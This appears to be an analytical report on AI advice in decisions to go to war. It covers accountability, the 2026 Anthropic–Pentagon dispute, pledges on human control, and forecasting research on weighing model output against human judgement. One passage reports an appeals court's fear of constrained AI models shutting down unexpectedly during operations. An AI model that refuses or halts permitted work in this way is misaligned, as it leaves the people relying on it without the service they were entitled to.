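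In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Toni Erskine and Steven Miller apply such concerns to the choice to start a war. They expect AI to affect this choice by advising leaders and by acting automatically, for example in response to a cyber-attack. They foresee four complications: machines may displace human judgement in ways that upset deterrence, people may defer to machines, the machines' opacity may undermine a war's legitimacy, and AI may change the workings of the institutions that decide on war.

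Opacity matters because a government that goes to war owes an explanation to its legislature, its public and other states. After the invasion of Iraq, a commission could trace the claim about mobile weapons plants to the source codenamed Curveball. If a government could say only that its model had predicted an attack, investigators could not trace the prediction in the same way. Erskine has also warned that leaders who see a machine as sharing the responsibility may feel less of it themselves and show less restraint. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on heads of government.

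### Who takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had limited control over the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology rather than the driver.

A Memex column on Elish's idea includes the case of the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. American investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver's carelessness justified some blame, but the driver also had the least say over how the car worked.

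In an armed force, the person in that position would more likely be an analyst or a junior officer than a head of government. The analyst who sent out the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship, for instance, may not have chosen the tool or the pace of work. A president can decide whether to adopt a system and how much checking to demand, so the complaint that a leader answers for a choice he or she did not fully control is weaker than it first looks. Ministers have long had to answer for mistakes made by others in their departments, which gives them a reason to find out what those departments are doing. It would be unjust to imprison a minister for an error nobody could have foreseen, but voters may still remove that minister from office.

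Having many people involved does not excuse any of them either. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors "the problem of many hands". If two engineers, an integrator and a colonel all ignore the same failed test, each may be fully to blame, because sharing blame does not reduce it. In practice, the hard part is finding out who knew about the test.

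The law of command responsibility may not cover a strike based on a false identification, although defenders of military AI can argue that it already assigns blame. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This liability requires an underlying crime, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If an officer honestly believes a false identification and strikes a school, there may be no crime for which a commander could be liable.

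Leaders are even harder to hold legally accountable for the decision to start a war. Starting one can be a crime of aggression, but the International Criminal Court cannot try citizens of non-member states for that crime unless the UN Security Council refers the case. The United States, Russia and China are not members, and each can veto a referral. A state that attacks unlawfully is still responsible under international law and owes reparation, even if its leaders consulted an AI model. Command responsibility therefore addresses part of the concern about how wars are fought, but little of the concern about the decision to start one.

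### A record of the advice

A better reply is that advice from a model can be easier to audit than private counsel. When an old friend tells a president over dinner to attack, there may be no record for an inspector to examine. Software can store the question, the documents it retrieved, the model's version and the answer. If a fault affects 1 per cent of logged approvals, an inspector who checks 300 of them at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example.

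The government gave Holmes's inquiry more than 958,000 documents, and these records let her compare the minute that a minister had signed in February 2015 with what Cabinet saw a few weeks later. But she also had powers to compel evidence, and she heard 115 witnesses. Even then, accountability was slow. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its investigation into six people whom the Royal Commission had referred, in March 2026, 11 years after the minister signed the minute.

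A log helps only if someone outside the office can read it. Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users, records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Leaders may also take sensitive questions elsewhere to avoid leaving a record. Even a complete log would not show how much weight a leader gave the model's answer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

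The companies that build the models also have influence, and in 2026 the question of who should limit a model's use went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and neither remaining restriction prohibited a general from asking Claude whether to start a war.

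On 27 February 2026, the day of a deadline Hegseth had set, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude it from defence contracts.

The government argues that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on. Commanders do need to know that a tool they have planned around will work.

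Anthropic argued that it knew how its models fail. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and thought existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. If that was true, the dispute was more about who could forbid a use than about any use the Pentagon planned. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

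Anthropic's veto over how the department used Claude existed only in the contract. The company could not see those uses directly or block them by technical means. A supplier has more power earlier, during training, which affects what a model will recommend or refuse. Judges on the federal appeals court in Washington relied on this point. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, but the judges found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

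The same reasoning would apply to any company that trains a model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Excluding Anthropic therefore changes which company's training shapes the advice but leaves the department just as dependent on a supplier.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, but on 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain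 Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the other covers "any person", and that the majority required no hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

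On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion stands until it does. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which is a much broader restriction than the two limits in the California record.

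A company is poorly suited to maintaining such limits permanently. Nobody elected its executives, their successors can drop the limits, and a competitor may never adopt them. But a promise to stay within the law is only as good as the law and its enforcement, and in secret programmes the department largely interprets the law for itself. A legislature could publicly set limits that bind both the department and every supplier. As long as Congress has not done so, a supplier's open refusal at least lets citizens see that there is a disagreement.

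Suppliers can also gain influence from inside the government, where it is harder to see. The leaders of Project Meridian, a Pentagon initiative on future military technology, include Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok is on GenAI.mil, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms maker Anduril. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the judge in a lawsuit over the panel's secrecy called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public". She ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records but has not yet ruled on whether the panel broke the law.

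### What the rules require

The rules that bind governments place few requirements on the advice they use. The UN Charter restricts when a state may use force, and the American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Both apply whether or not a model recommended the attack, but neither requires a government to disclose such a recommendation. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

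The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it, and it covers weapons, not software that a general uses to assess an enemy's intentions. In a defence act of December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A president could simply accept a model's recommendation and still satisfy that principle, as long as people carried out the order.

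The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for auditable methods and for training that reduces automation bias. In December 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 affirmed that international law applies to military AI and encouraged states to discuss the risks. The resolution is a recommendation and creates no new obligations, but states are still bound by the law it refers to.

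In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' written accounts include this. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader but less precise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In China's version, from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). "Control" is a stronger word than "involved", but Xinhua applied it to AI in general, not to military operations.

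Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It is a political pledge, and on Bessent's wording it requires only that a human be present. An officer who approved a major operation after 20 seconds would meet that requirement, as would a president who approved one after reading a single page. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American armed forces, but Frudd (2026) reported in November, in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, that Congress had passed neither.

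A stricter pledge between rivals would be hard to verify, because the satellites that count missile silos cannot show whether a Chinese or American commander read the evidence before approving a model's plan. Each government can still require that review of its own officers, because its inspectors can open the files.

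## How to weigh a model's output against independent judgement

An official who reviews a model's forecast can improve on it only by using information the model lacked or by judging some cases better. Research on expert prediction gives little reason to assume that officials will do either. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole. The clinicians clearly did better in at most one study.

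William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did so in 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data. In 2006 a meta-analysis led by Stefanía Ægisdóttir found statistical methods about 13 per cent more accurate.

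Consistency is part of the explanation. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) notes that the same person often gives different answers to identical questions, which a fixed rule never does. Language models have less of this advantage, since their advice in simulated crises often changed from one run to the next.

Political experts have a similar record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. As a group, they hardly did better than assigning every outcome an equal chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock's later research found a small number of people, called superforecasters, who do much better. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events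 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But ministers and generals are not chosen for their forecasting scores, so they probably predict more like Tetlock's experts than like superforecasters.

### AI systems and the best human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were about level with the best people on short-term questions. Metaculus regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead could easily be due to chance, though four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot. In September, AIs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone.

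A different test gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the old human baseline as a caveat.

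It is also unclear how much of this accuracy is the forecasters' own. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and both people and models could see the market's price before answering. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying that price would have earned 70.93 points. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points more, and the best AI system 5.67 more. Of the 527 sets of forecasts Dominus tested, 442 were worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while answering 50 per cent every time would score 50. An official who has already seen the price may therefore learn little from a model that has seen it too, and for a secret military plan there may be no informative price to copy.

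Leaders often need conditional forecasts, such as what an adversary will do if they strike or if they wait. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Researchers have also had little chance to test AI forecasts over several years. The best results come from specialised systems, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. An officer who asks a general chatbot will therefore probably get a less accurate forecast than those results suggest.

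Top human and AI forecasters can also be wrong together when the past is a poor guide. In summer 2026, both gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one.

An official whose forecasts have never been scored should assume that a leading AI forecasting system is more accurate than they are on short-term questions of fact. This does not settle whether the official's view can improve the answer.

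### How much weight a less accurate view deserves

Suppose a model and an official each estimate how many months a rival needs before it can test a new missile. Neither consistently guesses too high or too low. Let m be the model's typical error, meaning the square root of its average squared error, let h be the official's, and let r be the correlation between their errors. If the leader puts a weight of w on the model's estimate and 1 − w on the official's, the average squared error of the combination is

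w²m² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rmh.

This is smallest when

w = (h² − rmh) / (m² + h² − 2rmh).

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger introduced this way of combining forecasts in 1969. If the official's typical error is twice the model's, so that m = 1 and h = 2, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the model is 0.8. The squared error falls from the model's 1 to 0.8, so the official's judgement improves the forecast even though it is half as accurate. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.25, the weight on the model rises to 0.875 and the squared error falls only to 0.94. At r = 0.5, the weight on the model is 1 and the official's judgement adds nothing.

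More generally, a less accurate official improves the estimate only if r is below m/h. An official whose errors are four times the model's helps only if the correlation is below 0.25, while one who is as accurate as the model helps at any correlation below 1. When r is above m/h, the formula gives the official a negative weight, which moves the estimate away from the official's judgement. That would be reckless when r is a rough estimate, and using the model alone is more sensible.

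Giving the model and the human equal weight can produce a worse judgement than the model's alone. If the model's typical error is m = 1, the human's is h = 2 and the errors are unrelated, a simple average has an expected squared error of 1.25, compared with 1 for the model. Csaszar and colleagues found a similar loss when they asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one, the best human's had 0.45, and the two combined had 0.67. The researchers combined rankings using simple averages and votes, so giving the human less weight might have avoided the loss. Adding weak bots to strong ones also hurts. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, while the ten best trailed by 0.26.

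Independence can make up for some lack of accuracy. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok 4 improved groups of AI forecasters more than its accuracy alone would suggest, because its predictions were less like the others'. But the gain can be tiny even when errors are weakly correlated. In one comparison in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), the errors of people and a language model had a correlation of 0.175. Recalibrating the human forecasts halved their squared error, and adding the model then reduced it by less than 1 per cent. In another comparison, the correlation was 0.995 and the model added nothing.

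### A warning in a crisis

The weighting formula suits two estimates of the same quantity. An alarm is a piece of evidence, and evidence changes the odds. Take again the model that catches 90 per cent of attacks and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of quiet periods. Its alarm is 18 times likelier if an attack is coming. An official who puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, then hears the alarm. If the official's estimate comes from entirely separate evidence, the odds become 18 to 19:

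18 / (18 + 19) ≈ 0.49.

But suppose the model reacted to satellite photographs that the official had already studied and fully taken into account in the 5 per cent estimate. The alarm then adds no new information, and the chance of an attack is still 5 per cent.

The overlap in evidence matters far more here than the model's accuracy. If the model caught every attack instead of 90 per cent of them, the probability of an attack, given separate evidence, would rise only from 49 to 51 per cent. If the official had already seen the photographs, it would be 5 per cent instead of 49. Under the threshold rule, acting at 49 per cent is justified if the harm from a false alarm is slightly less than the benefit of meeting a real attack. At 5 per cent, the harm must be less than one-nineteenth of the benefit.

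If the official and the model rely on separate evidence, their probabilities should not be averaged, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. The official's evidence has already raised the odds of attack about tenfold from the earlier base rate of 1 in 200, to a probability of 5 per cent. The model's alarm multiplies those odds by another 18, which brings the probability to 49 per cent. Averaging the official's 5 per cent with the roughly 8 per cent implied by the base rate and the alarm alone would give only 6.5 per cent.

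Most cases will fall between full overlap and none. A staff officer could remove the photographs and run the model again. If the model still raises an alarm, and such alarms are only three times as likely before an attack as in a quiet period, the odds of an attack become 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. The figure of three has to come from the model's record on past cases without photographs. If no such record exists, the official can give the leader the range from 5 to 49 per cent and explain that the answer depends on the degree of overlap.

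### When people and models work together

If a person's judgement and a model's output are combined with the best weights, the result can never be worse than the better of the two alone. In practice, people have to choose the weights case by case, and they often choose badly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

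The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, but outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better. In one experiment, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent, and together they reached 69. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the pair reached 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If they are right, human review works best on tasks that people already do better than the AI.

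Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. The second estimate is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. People checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

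Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense for strategic advice. If an official and a model both estimate the chance of war from the same file, they will tend to duplicate each other. If the model estimates the base rate while the official finds out what the foreign minister said yesterday, each supplies information the other lacks.

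It seems a model can improve people's forecasts even when its advice is poor. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave some forecasters a language model built to forecast well and others one built to be overconfident and neglect base rates. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the two assistants improved the 991 participants' accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. The reason is unknown. Talking through a question may help people whatever the assistant tells them, in which case the gain does not show that they could tell good advice from bad.

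People can follow a fixed rule instead of deciding case by case how much weight to give a model's output. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across many kinds of data, including 21,302 geopolitical forecasts by 500 people, this method was more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed less human work.

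Suppose a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. Each person is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and all their errors are independent. The first person and the AI agree on the right answer in 56 per cent of cases. They disagree in 38 per cent, and the second person settles 70 per cent of those correctly, so the method is right about 83 per cent of the time. Three people deciding by majority vote would be right 78 per cent of the time. But if the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the method is right only 89 per cent of the time, and the office would do better to follow the AI. An armed force would miss this if it compared the method only with unaided people and not with the AI alone.

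These averages also don't reflect how serious each error is, which may matter most to a leader. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten sound recommendations and stops one disastrous strike lowers the office's accuracy but may still be worth having.

### A procedure for using the advice

The formula and the crisis example suggest six steps. They are meant for forecasts and assessments that could change a strategic decision, because nobody could apply them to every map label.

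1. Record a judgement before seeing the model's output.
2. Trace the sources behind both.
3. Ask what would change each answer.
4. Seek a check that uses different evidence.
5. Demand more when a mistake would be costly or irreversible.
6. Log the decision and the reasons for it.

The record in the first step can be a probability and two lines on the evidence, which takes a minute or two. Without it, an official who reads the model's estimate of 60 per cent and then settles on 55 cannot tell how much of that judgement is independent. But writing a judgement down can make people stubborn. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help, and those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. A staff can reduce this problem by treating the first judgement as one input to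 a combined estimate and having someone other than the official work out that estimate.

Tracing sources shows how much the official's evidence overlaps with the model's. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a British study for the government's intelligence assessors, found that decision-makers trusted AI-based intelligence more when ordinary sources confirmed it. That is sensible only if the ordinary sources are separate from the model's. A human analyst's report adds little if it relies on the same satellite photographs as the model, however easy the report is to understand.

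The third step applies to people as well as models. Staff can reword the question, remove one document at a time and see whether the model's answer changes. They can also ask the official what evidence would raise a 5 per cent estimate to 30 per cent. If the official cannot think of any, the estimate may reflect a fixed belief about the adversary, like Israel's certainty in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal.

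For the fourth step, a second model that reads the same file is a poor check because models share many of their errors, so it is better to use different evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes research in which AI agents that each received separate evidence revised their forecasts more substantively, and were less prone to herding, than agents that all saw the same material. Officials could call an embassy, get a new photograph, or consult an analyst who has seen neither the alarm nor the file.

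Higher stakes make it more valuable to check whether a forecast is true, but they do not make the forecast less likely to be true. This applies to ignoring a warning as well as to acting on one, because the results of ignoring it can also be irreversible, as when an attack destroys an air force on the ground. An office that demands extra proof for warnings but not for reassurances has in effect decided that a false alarm is worse than a missed attack.

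Besides providing accountability, the log is the only way to estimate m, h and r, and these estimates require many cases. If 25 logged forecasts show a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.75, which is too wide to tell whether an official with twice the model's error adds anything. With 400 forecasts and the same correlation, it runs from 0.42 to 0.57. Nuclear crises are too rare to provide that many cases. A government can log forecasts of troop movements, diplomatic visits and missile tests instead, but an official who predicts these well may still misjudge a crisis.

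### Testing the procedure on past failures

The second step alone would probably have stopped the report about the Chinese ship and exposed the single source behind the claim about mobile weapons plants in Iraq. The fourth step would have been harder in the Iraqi case, because American officers could not question Curveball. At the US Army War College, a team that had sketched its own plan first could have compared it with the model's and might have noticed the missing resources sooner.

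The procedure would not have saved Iran Air Flight 655. The crew of the Vincennes had only minutes to decide and had already formed the wrong judgement on their own, and writing that judgement down might have strengthened it.

Such tests are also too easy, because everyone now knows where the mistake was. A fair test would randomly assign staffs to use the procedure or work as usual, and would include cases in which the model is right and the officials are wrong. It should measure how many good warnings the procedure delays or weakens, as well as how many bad ones it stops.

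Existing recommendations mostly cover what to do before a crisis. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to decide when and where their forces may use decision support systems, to train and qualify operators, to recertify units regularly, to appoint an officer responsible for AI and to document incidents. Hughes and colleagues propose a formal accreditation programme, training for analysts and decision-makers, and standard wording for the limits of AI-based intelligence. They also want technical details to be available on request and experts to offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings.

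The six steps depend on many of these recommendations. An official cannot judge how often a model raises false alarms unless somebody has tested it, and certification and accreditation are meant to provide that testing. CSET's records of incidents would help too, but officials cannot work out a model's accuracy from its mistakes alone, because they also need the cases it got right. Neither set of recommendations includes having the official make a judgement before seeing the output. This is the easiest step to add, and it has to come first because an official cannot go back to not knowing the model's answer after reading it.

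Hughes and colleagues' expert briefing could become a weakness if it remains optional, because a leader in a hurry is the most likely to decline it. For a decision to use force, the staff could instead put three lines in the brief itself: what the model contributed, which sources both the model and the human assessment used, and how often the model had been wrong on similar questions.

### The cost of delay

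Every check takes time, and an attack may come before the check is finished. Hughes and colleagues warn that intelligence services that do not use AI may miss patterns and fail to give warning. A slow checking procedure could have the same effect.

A check is worth its delay only if it could change the decision. The official described earlier, whose estimate has reached 49 per cent, might be deciding whether to board a foreign ship. Boarding might bring a benefit of 100 if the threat is real and do harm of 100 if it is not. Boarding at once would then gain 49 and lose 51 on average, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. A check that settled the question would let the government board only if the threat was real, for an average gain of 49. Even if the delay halved the benefit, the check would still be worth making.

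If the action is instead moving aircraft to other bases, with the same benefit of 100 but a harm of only 5, acting at once gains about 46 on average. A perfect check could raise that to 49 at most, so if waiting would lose more than about 5 per cent of the benefit, the aircraft should move first and the staff should check afterwards. Moving the aircraft can also give the government more time to decide, because it has less reason to strike early once they are safe. The exception is a move that the other side might mistake for preparation to attack, where the harm is much greater than 5.

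Human forecasting is often too slow for a crisis. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model does a week's worth of human research in half an hour. A government that wants independent human forecasts in a crisis therefore needs a standing panel that already follows the likely adversaries and updates its estimates every week. Its members would have to work without the government's model, or their estimates would soon resemble the model's.

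When leaders have only minutes, they cannot trace sources or consult a panel. They can prepare by deciding in advance which kinds of evidence could justify each response, which actions no alarm alone can justify, and who may stop an automatic response. Decisions made calmly in peacetime may fit the crisis badly, but without them leaders would have to improvise under the conditions that misled the crew of the Vincennes.

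### When to defer to the model

Deferring to a model's output is right when the model has proved more accurate on many comparable cases and the official has no separate evidence. Sorting satellite images, predicting when engines will need repair and estimating next month's violence in a country already at war can all meet this test. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a human who makes the final decision on a task the model does better only adds errors. They suggest that people contribute more by framing the question, gathering the information and acting on the forecast.

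Their own evidence comes from forecasting Kickstarter projects, a favourable setting because the descriptions are standard, the results arrive within weeks, and no enemy is trying to deceive the forecaster. Even if a model's record justifies deferring to it on such questions, that record does not justify deferring to it on what a foreign leader will do after an ultimatum.

It can also be right to defer to a model without a long track record when time is very short and a false alarm would do little harm. If a model warns that a missile is heading for a base, the people there should take shelter before anyone asks about its sources. The same warning would not justify a retaliatory strike.

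Meehl gave a useful example of when to make an exception to a formula. The formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. In the crisis example, a source might tell the official by telephone that the movements are part of an exercise. If the source is ten times more likely to say this when no attack is coming than when one is, the chance of an attack falls from 49 per cent to about 9 per cent.

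People too often think they have found a "broken leg", an exceptional fact that justifies overriding the model. An official who rejects a forecast because this adversary "feels different" is doing what Meehl's clinicians did, which usually made their predictions less accurate. An override should therefore name a specific fact that the model did not have and that somebody else can check. If an office's overrides have made its forecasts less accurate over several hundred logged routine cases, the office should stop overriding the model on those questions.
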